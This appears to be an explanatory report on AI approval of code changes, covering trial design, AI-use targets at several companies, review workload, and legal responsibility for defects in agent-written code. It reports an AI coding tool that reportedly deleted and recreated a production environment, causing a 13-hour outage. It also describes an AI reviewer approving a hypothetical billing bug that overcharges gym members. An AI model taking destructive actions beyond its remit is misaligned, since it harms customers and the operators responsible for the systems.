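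The study and the company reports therefore don't contradict each other. The reports show that safe changes rarely fail after an AI approves them, and the study shows that public pull requests with only automated comments often aren't merged. Neither measures how many defects an AI approver lets through compared with a person.

### A randomized trial

Assigning changes at random would remove most of these problems, but none of the four companies describes doing so. A company with enough eligible changes could do it as follows.

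To test an approval policy, an organization first defines which changes the AI may approve, and its written controls must allow AI approval for them. A program then randomly assigns each eligible pull request to AI or human approval. A pull request keeps its assignment if the author closes and reopens it, so authors can't use reopening to get the faster route. Pull requests that build on one another get the same assignment. Both groups go through the same tests and other required checks. Human reviewers work as they normally do, including any skimming, because that is the review the AI would replace.

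The company counts each change in the group it was assigned to, even if the AI refuses it and a person later approves it. Otherwise the AI group would lose its doubtful changes while the human group kept them. After perhaps 60 days, someone who doesn't know the group assignments traces incidents, reverts and later bug fixes back to the original changes. The company then compares the two groups on these outcomes and on the hours people spent on reviews and repairs.

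The main obstacle to a trial is the number of changes it needs. Suppose people let through a serious fault in 0.4% of eligible changes, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing if the AI lets through twice as many. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 5,900 changes in each group. Even if every change in Vercel's repository were eligible, the trial would take about 29 weeks. A team with 50 eligible changes a week would need four and a half years. Anthropic's monorepo receives more than 30,000 changes a day, so if a tenth were eligible, a trial there would have enough changes in four days, but would then have to wait for any failures to appear.

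The company should also decide beforehand how much worse a result it will accept from the AI. A trial may find no significant difference because it was too small, so the company should check that the likely range of the difference stays within that limit.

A smaller team can test its reviewers by planting faults in pull requests that a script closes before they can merge. It randomly sends each one to the AI or to a person who doesn't know which pull requests are tests. Because reviewers miss planted faults far more often than ordinary changes cause incidents, about 90 faults each for the AI and the human reviewers would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer that catches 70% from one that catches 50%. The result depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, so the team should copy them from its own past bugs, including some that a human reviewer caught.

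## AI adoption targets and review duties

Many companies that set approval rules for code also set targets for AI use or code output. The engineers who have to meet these targets usually also have to review their colleagues' changes, and time spent reviewing seldom counts toward a target.

Some targets measure usage, such as how many engineers use AI tools each week or how many tokens (the units of text that models process and suppliers bill for) they consume. Others measure output, such as merged pull requests per engineer. A few companies have tied AI use to hiring or dismissal.

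### Targets at five companies

| Company | What it required or encouraged | Review duty reported with it | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Weekly AI use by over 80% of developers; much higher output from some retail teams | A disputed sign-off rule, and two reviewers for critical systems | November 2026: customer results matter more than the amount of AI use |
| Meta | Heavy token use, which an employee's leaderboard ranked | None mentioned | Leaderboard gone by May 2026; its technology chief still favored heavy use |
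| Microsoft | Heavy token use, according to press reports | None mentioned | May 2026: one division canceled its Claude Code licenses over cost |
| Shopify | Effective AI use by every employee | None mentioned | Policy of April 2025 |
| Coinbase | Use of AI coding tools, on pain of dismissal | None mentioned | Dismissals reported in August 2025 |

Amazon has the best-documented AI adoption program. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarizes an internal document that Business Insider obtained. Amazon's retail division wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February. The division also expected at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold within the year. According to People Matters, the document cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes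 a target.

A leaderboard called KiroRank ranked Amazon employees by AI use, and some ran pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon told staff that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees suspected managers of checking them anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management complained they weren't using AI enough.

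Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May and described it as an informal tracker that a group of employees had built. Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* reports that the company now counts "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. In October, Amazon told engineers that not every task needs AI (Kobie 2026, *Our most prolific engineers*). By November, it had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use (Bishop 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*).

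A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard for about 85,000 workers, and Meta took it down after press coverage. Meta's approval rules, including the RADAR system, depend on the risk of a change and not on how much AI its author used. According to the Miami Herald, Microsoft's Experiences and Devices division moved its engineers from Claude Code to GitHub's Copilot.

The Shopify and Coinbase policies are older and may have changed. Shopify made effective AI use a "fundamental expectation" of every employee, and its chief executive wanted teams to show that AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more staff. Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

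### Amazon's sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had added a review duty to its push for AI. Amazon denies it.

The dispute began with an earlier outage in December 2025, when an Amazon Web Services tool that customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls".

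The retail website then had four serious incidents in one week. NDTV, summarizing another Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of them:

- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers.
- On 5 March, an outage cost 6.3 million orders. Someone had released a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

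Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's systems, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change under the note. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, citing the Financial Times' comparison of two versions of the document.

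Amazon replied in a public post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The post is not entirely consistent, because it first says that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" and only later mentions the tool's bad advice. In the same post, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

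A different rule may explain part of the disagreement. NDTV reports that Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, which he called "controlled friction". To change these systems, engineers had to get two reviewers, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Because this rule depends on which system a change touches, Amazon could impose it and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users. This doesn't explain the seniority requirement in the briefing note. Treadwell may have proposed that requirement and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread the note. A company shouldn't cite Amazon as a precedent for senior sign-off, since Amazon says it has no such rule.

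The reported rule would probably not have prevented the worst outage, because the 5 March change skipped the approval process. In the 2 March incident, the engineer acted on an AI's advice and might not have thought of the result as an AI-assisted change. Requiring two reviewers for every change to a critical system avoids that problem.

A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes also conflicts with a usage target, because labeling a change as AI-assisted improves the team's adoption figures but makes the engineer wait for a senior colleague's approval. The rule adds to senior engineers' work. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that this work would have fallen on a workforce that Amazon had cut by more than 30,000 since October. Amazon disputes that the cuts contributed to the outages.

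### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how an output target affects review. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure.

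The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened in early 2025. Some of that growth came from changes that affected everyone at the company. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use, though they are more certain that there was an increase than of its exact size.

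The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

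The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. This increase accounted for nearly all the additional human reviewing. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate policy.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and the merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, the researchers acknowledge that these measures miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Reverts per developer also rose about 1.4 times, though more slowly than pull requests.

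Engineers probably didn't game the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. In the study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and features grew faster than pull requests overall. So the increase in output was probably real, though the study can't measure its value. The count of merged pull requests reflected that gain but not the loss of human review.

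### Honeycomb's count of incidents

In August 2025, Honeycomb's founders asked every employee to aim to double their productivity over the next year. The company's merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Honeycomb notes that its average day has about half as many merges, and that it also hired engineers and reorganized its work during the period.

Honeycomb averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The average for those two quarters was about 2.3 times the 2024 rate, while merged pull requests ran at about 2.5 times their earlier level. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. But from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, incidents rose by two-thirds while throughput stayed about flat.

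Honeycomb doesn't let AI approve its changes. People take part in reviewing even the changes its autonomous agent writes without supervision. This human review didn't stop incidents from growing with volume. The company doesn't report how closely its reviewers read, so it's unclear whether deeper review would have helped. It reports strain on the teams that handled the incidents but no catastrophic failure, and credits safeguards such as feature flags and limited permissions with preventing one.

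### Why the target and the duty conflict

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, merges ten pull requests and reviews ten for colleagues. Careful reviews take half an hour each, five hours in total, which leaves her 35 hours for her own changes, or 3.5 hours each. If she skims each review in three minutes, she saves 4.5 hours and can merge about 1.3 more changes a week. Her score rises by 13%, and her colleagues are pleased because their changes merge faster. She gains from skimming even if she would prefer to read the code.

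Other targets, such as token leaderboards, have the same effect. Reading a diff uses no tokens, so an engineer who studies a colleague's code falls behind one who asks an AI to review it. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer, a security researcher at Checkmarx, attributes the fall in human review to pressure from markets, managers and investors to ship faster.

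Output targets reward the engineers who produce the most, and those engineers may also get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. About 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. But the rate fell below 30% for people the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably those who run many agents at once. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

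### The case for mandates

Supporters of mandates argue that people don't change how they work unless someone pushes them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made this point to Roytburg, though he also criticized Amazon's leaderboard. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, says his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens, and he estimates that this engineer is five to ten times more productive.

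TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's claim that an AI assistant cut the time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours and saved 4,500 developer years. Engineers shipped nearly 80% of the AI's proposed changes without editing them. This could mean the changes were good or that engineers didn't review them closely.

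He and colleagues' results support the mandates in one respect. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first adopted AI but doubled after about nine months of use, so a company that judged the tools after a few weeks might have given up too early. However, the date of the mandate had little effect, and the gains followed each developer's own use. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to the tools, which many companies with mandates don't. Doubling also seems to be exceptional, since Honeycomb cites a study of about 400 companies in which AI usage rose by 65% and pull requests by only about 8%.

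### A target that counts review

Before accepting an output target, a team should work out how many changes its people can review:

changes per week = reviewers × review hours each ÷ (share that needs a person × hours per review)

If a person must approve every change, a team of 12 engineers who each review for five hours a week, at half an hour per change, can merge at most 120 changes a week. A target of 200 works only if AI approves at least 40% of them, and a target of 300 only if AI approves at least 60%. Whoever sets the output target is in effect also setting the approval policy, and should have to agree to both together. Otherwise, reviewers will skim changes to meet the target.

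He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside throughput, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For the subscription company in the earlier examples, this could become a target with five parts:

1. The team counts a change 60 days after it merges, and only if it is still in place and had the approvals its tier requires.
2. The target applies to the whole team, so an hour of review that helps a colleague isn't a loss to the reviewer.
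3. Nobody reviews for more than five hours a week. If the Tier 2 and Tier 3 queue exceeds that, the team merges less and the company lowers the target.
4. Performance reviews give reviewing the same weight as writing code. Managers judge it from a random sample of approvals and from planted faults, and ignore the number of approvals or comments.
5. The company uses token counts to manage its budget and for nothing else.

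The company can then go through the ways an engineer might raise the number without doing useful work.

| Shortcut | What happens under this target |
|---|---|
| Approve a colleague's change unread | Still helps the team's count, but the sample or a planted fault may expose it |
| Merge faulty code and repair it later | A change that the team reverts within 60 days doesn't count |
| Run pointless AI tasks | Gains nothing |
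| Hide that AI wrote a change | Gains nothing, because approval depends on the tier |
| Move risky files into Tier 1 | The engineer needs the platform team's approval, since the policy itself is in Tier 3 |
| Split one change into five | Still raises the count |

A team close to its target might leave a bad change in place until day 61, so the company should count an incident against the target whether or not anyone reverts the change that caused it. Splitting pull requests is harder to prevent, since small changes are also easier to review. The company can watch the median size of its pull requests, as He and colleagues did, and ask questions if it falls sharply while the count rises.

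## Responsibility for defects in merged agent code

Whatever targets a company sets, some faulty changes will merge without a person reading them. Suppose the earlier billing mistake reaches customers. An engineer at a chain of gyms asks a coding agent to add a column to the monthly billing report, and the agent reads the payment provider's cents as dollars. Company policy lets an AI reviewer approve changes to reports. The reviewer approves this one, and it merges. Nobody remembered that the company charges its members from that report. Overnight, the chain charges 400 members $2,000 each instead of $20.

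"Who is responsible?" can then mean who repairs the code, who answers inside the company for letting the change through, who compensates the members, or who makes sure the company learns from the defect. When one engineer wrote a change and a colleague approved it, those two could often handle all of these except compensation.

Repair is the easiest job to assign because it depends on access and knowledge, not fault. The on-call payments engineer should stop the charges even if she has never seen the change. Learning from the defect depends on who can change the process. A new agent session starts from the same instructions as the last one, so someone with permission has to add the provider's units to those instructions or a recorded payment to the tests.

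It is harder to say who is accountable for the decision. In the Photoroom essay on sign-off, Zaremba-Pike imagines an incident after which everyone can point to someone else. Product didn't choose the implementation, the reviewing engineer didn't shape the approach, and leadership wanted more output. He expects customers and regulators to keep looking for a person or team to hold responsible, and doubts that many leaders are ready to answer "the workflow".

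### Four rules for who answers

The first possible rule holds the person who started the agent responsible for the result, much as the Linux kernel and LLVM projects do with their contributors. At the gym, this is the engineer who wrote the request. She could have mentioned the units, so the rule gives her a reason to instruct the agent carefully and check its output. But under company policy, changes to reports didn't need human review. The rule also fits badly when a product manager starts an agent from a chat, because a product manager can answer for requesting the new column but not for how the code handles currency. The same is true when a scheduled job starts an agent without anyone asking.

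A rule that makes the approver responsible for defects leaves the gym with nobody to ask, because the approver was an AI. A company might fix this by putting a person's name on AI approvals, but those records would be false, as some of Bashi's were. The rule is reasonable for changes that people approve, provided they had time to read the changes.

A third rule makes the team that owns the code responsible for every fault in it. That team has to keep working with the code, so it has good reason to write tests. But at the gym, a data team owns the report, a payments team owns the charges, and the fault was in the connection between the two. Neither team had decided that an AI could approve changes to reports. The rule would be fairer if each team could require its own approval for changes to its files and the files it depends on.

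The last candidate is whoever set the approval policy, here the head of engineering. She could have asked what reads the reports before she allowed AI approval for them. She may never see any of the thousands of changes merged under her policy, but she can answer for them as a group by saying what failure rate the company accepted, whether anyone was checking a sample, and whether she expected errors of this kind. If a committee sets the policy, one named person should still sign it so that someone is responsible for it.

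When nobody read the change, this last rule seems the best of the four, though it doesn't cover every question:

| Question | Who, at the gym | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who repairs the fault? | The payments engineer on call, then the data team | One can stop the charges, and the other knows the report |
| Who answers for the lack of a reader? | The head of engineering | She could have required one |
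| Who answers for the request? | The engineer who started the agent | She wrote it |
| Who compensates the members? | The company | The members dealt with the company |
| Who makes sure the company learns? | The data team and the head of engineering | They can change the tests, the agents' instructions and the policy |

### Blame without control

One objection to all of these rules is that nobody should answer for what they couldn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when organizations ignore this objection. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

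One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which misled them.

Air France Flight 447 is a closer parallel to code approval. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is considered at fault.

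An approval policy can create the same trap. Suppose the gym had required its engineer to approve every change that the AI reviewer passed, and she received 40 a day, more than she could read carefully. The company could then call the AI's review advice and hold her responsible for the billing error.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The blame went to the manufacturer because the technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a publicized accident. A company should therefore find out what each person could see before it names a cause.

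The objection is strong against blaming the engineer, and stronger against blaming someone who clicked "approve" 40 times a day. It is weaker against the head of engineering, who had control earlier, like a driver who chose to keep driving before he fell asleep and couldn't steer. The objection also doesn't excuse the company from paying, since the members had even less control than anyone working for the gym. Elish's argument concerns public blame and leaves legal liability aside.

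### What reviewers expect from the person behind an agent

Reviewers already ask who will take responsibility for agent-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests by AI. It asked how likely they were to accept, without requesting further explanation, a change that passed its tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

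| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganizing code without changing its behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The questions about human-written changes always came first, and those about AI-written changes put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The gap is largest for changes that claim to preserve behavior, and Athena's incident followed a claim of this kind.

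Before reviewing an AI-written change, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria to every pull request. The most common reason to postpone a review was a vague, AI-generated description, which 64.9% selected.

Respondents generally thought stricter treatment was a fair response to missing evidence or effort, but not to AI use itself. For suspected low-effort AI submissions from newcomers, 55.6% would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change, while 12.6% would close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output. Many reviewers also described a loss of goodwill. They gave patient, detailed feedback when they could see human effort, and otherwise only checked whether the change was safe to merge.

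Rahman and colleagues call the work that a poorly explained change leaves to reviewers "reviewability debt". AI approval can postpone this work. If an AI approves the billing change and nobody has written down the change's assumptions, the on-call engineer, rather than a reviewer, has to work them out at night while members are losing money.

The answers are self-reported, and the volunteers came largely from open-source projects. The survey concerns people who review AI-written code, so it offers little direct evidence on how a company should assign responsibility after an AI approval. It does show that a rule requiring a named maintainer would match what many reviewers already want.

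### What a vendor's terms leave with the customer

Whether the gym can recover its losses from the company that sold it the agent depends first on which contract applies. Anthropic's commercial terms cover Claude Code used through its API or its Team and Enterprise plans, and its consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans. An engineer who does company work on a personal Pro plan may therefore put that work under consumer terms.

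According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives and summarizes companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms that took effect in June 2025 give the customer ownership of what Claude produces and require each side to cover certain costs the other incurs from intellectual property claims. A separate ConductAtlas summary adds that the customer bears third-party claims connected with its use of the service. So Anthropic may help if somebody claims that generated code infringes their copyright. But if the members sue over their bills, the gym should expect to pay, and it might have to cover Anthropic's costs if they also sue Anthropic.

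Anthropic's consumer terms offer even less. According to a July 2026 record by ConductAtlas, Anthropic disclaims all warranties on its services, outputs and actions. The disclaimer for actions is relevant when an agent can open or approve a pull request.

Trial products may have even weaker terms. In an older version of its commercial terms, from 2024 or earlier, Anthropic provided beta services "as-is", described them as unsuitable for production use and declined responsibility for customers' reliance on them. Claude Ship and Copilot's approvals both launched as trial products, so customers should check their current contracts for a similar clause.

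Other vendors' contracts may differ. Before letting AI approve changes, a company should find out whether the vendor guarantees anything about the output, who pays if one of the company's own customers sues, and whether the contract caps damages. A vendor has some reason to refuse this risk, because it can't know that a report feeds a payment system. The buyer can find out, and should consider the risk when deciding whether to go without a human reviewer.

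### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people for certain kinds of damage from defects, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, an error that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) addresses. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt matching national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

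According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or as an online service. Source code on its own counts as information, which the rules don't cover. The consolidated text omits the preamble.

The gym's members would probably get nothing under the directive. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Overcharging causes purely economic loss, which doesn't trigger liability by itself. The members would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law.

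Suppose instead that an agent confuses kilometers with miles in the gym's treadmill software, and a runner falls because the belt moves too fast. The runner has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody reviewed the code, nor does the runner have to prove that nobody did. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That would be hard here, because timing the belt with a stopwatch would have revealed it.

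Several other rules matter to a company that merges agent-written code:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the cause was a software update under its control, which would include a merged change that it ships to customers.
- An update can bring an older product under the new directive if it amounts to a substantial modification, roughly one that changes what the product does in an unforeseen way and adds risk. A routine fix probably wouldn't.
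- A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include agents' session logs and an AI reviewer's verdicts. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the company may rebut this.
- Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, long after GitHub has deleted most of its audit log.
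- The company owes an injured person the full amount even if a third party contributed to the damage, and no contract can limit this.

The gym therefore couldn't reduce the runner's compensation by blaming the agent's vendor. It could try to recover money from the vendor afterwards, but it is unclear whether a coding agent that writes a bad line is a defective product. The question is harder for an AI reviewer, because when a product exists to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, and a lawyer could argue that an AI reviewer is similar because it is meant to catch defects before they cause damage. Even if that argument succeeded, the vendor's contract might limit what the gym could recover.

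Member states must publish final appeal judgments under the directive, and the European Commission must set up a public database of them. Companies will be able to search it for rulings on software whose code no person read.

### Security duties and negligence

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security duties for makers of products with digital elements. As adopted, it requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including a security risk assessment and regular security tests, apply from 11 December 2027.

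The billing error isn't a security flaw, so the Act has little relevance to it. The Act could apply if an agent removed a permission check from the gym's mobile app and an attacker used the gap to read members' records. It doesn't require a person to read every change, but 24 hours is a short time for a company where nobody knows the code. Under the product liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead a court to presume a defect, if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

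Negligence law in the United States varies by state, but a claimant generally must show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and caused harm as a result. The absence of a human reader matters much more here, because the court has to decide whether merging the code without one was reasonable. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the size of the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss.

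Suppose the gym refunds its members but still loses $100,000 to bank fees and staff time. If human review would prevent one such error in every 1,000 changes to reports, reviewing a change saves $100 on average and costs perhaps $50, so skipping review looks careless. If it would prevent only one in 5,000, reviewing a change saves $20, and the gym could defend its policy. Courts seldom calculate this precisely, but a company that has measured what its human reviewers catch can make this argument. Without that data, it would be guessing. Other companies' use of AI approval would help its defense but wouldn't settle the question, because a court can find a whole industry's practice careless.

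Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties to a contract. The gym's members would probably do better suing for breach of contract or under consumer protection law.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere and concerned incorrect information, not defective code, but a company that blames its coding agent for a defect should expect a similar ruling.

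### A post-incident review for code that nobody read

After an ordinary incident, the author and the approver can explain what they were thinking. The gym instead has to reconstruct the decision from records. Some of those records disappear quickly, so someone should save the agent's session logs on the first day.

Rahman and colleagues propose that pull requests carry a "stewardship trace" that shows what an agent generated, what a person revised, which checks ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. The same items make a good start for a post-incident review, along with some that concern the policy:

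| What to record | The gym's entry |
|---|---|
| Who read the code before it merged | Nobody; the AI reviewer approved it under the rule for reports |
| The request, word for word, and who made it | The engineer asked for a new column and didn't mention units |
| The models and instruction files in use | The versions on the day of the merge |
| What a person revised | Nothing |
| What the tests checked | Totals that the agent had calculated itself, in dollars |
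| Which assumption failed | That the provider's amounts were in dollars; nobody had written this down |
| Why the policy allowed the merge | The report folder was on the low-risk list, with no note that the payment system reads it |
| What people could have known | The engineer didn't know that the report fed the charges, and the payments team got no notice |
| Who maintains the code now | The data team |

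The first entry should say "nobody" if that is true, since "reviewed and approved" would hide the fact that matters most for the next decision. "Human error" and "AI error" are also poor entries for the cause, because neither shows what to change.

The gym can then run two experiments. The first is to give the original change to the same AI reviewer ten times. If the reviewer flags the error in eight runs, the company was unlucky and a second review might have helped. If it never flags the error, it probably has a blind spot that more runs won't fix. The second is to plant the same fault in the review queues of a few engineers who haven't heard about the incident. If they approve it too, requiring human approval wouldn't have prevented the error, and the money is better spent on tests.

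Someone should also search other merged changes for the same assumption, since agents working from the same instructions may have repeated it. The head of engineering should sign the finished review, because she has to decide whether an AI may keep approving changes to reports.
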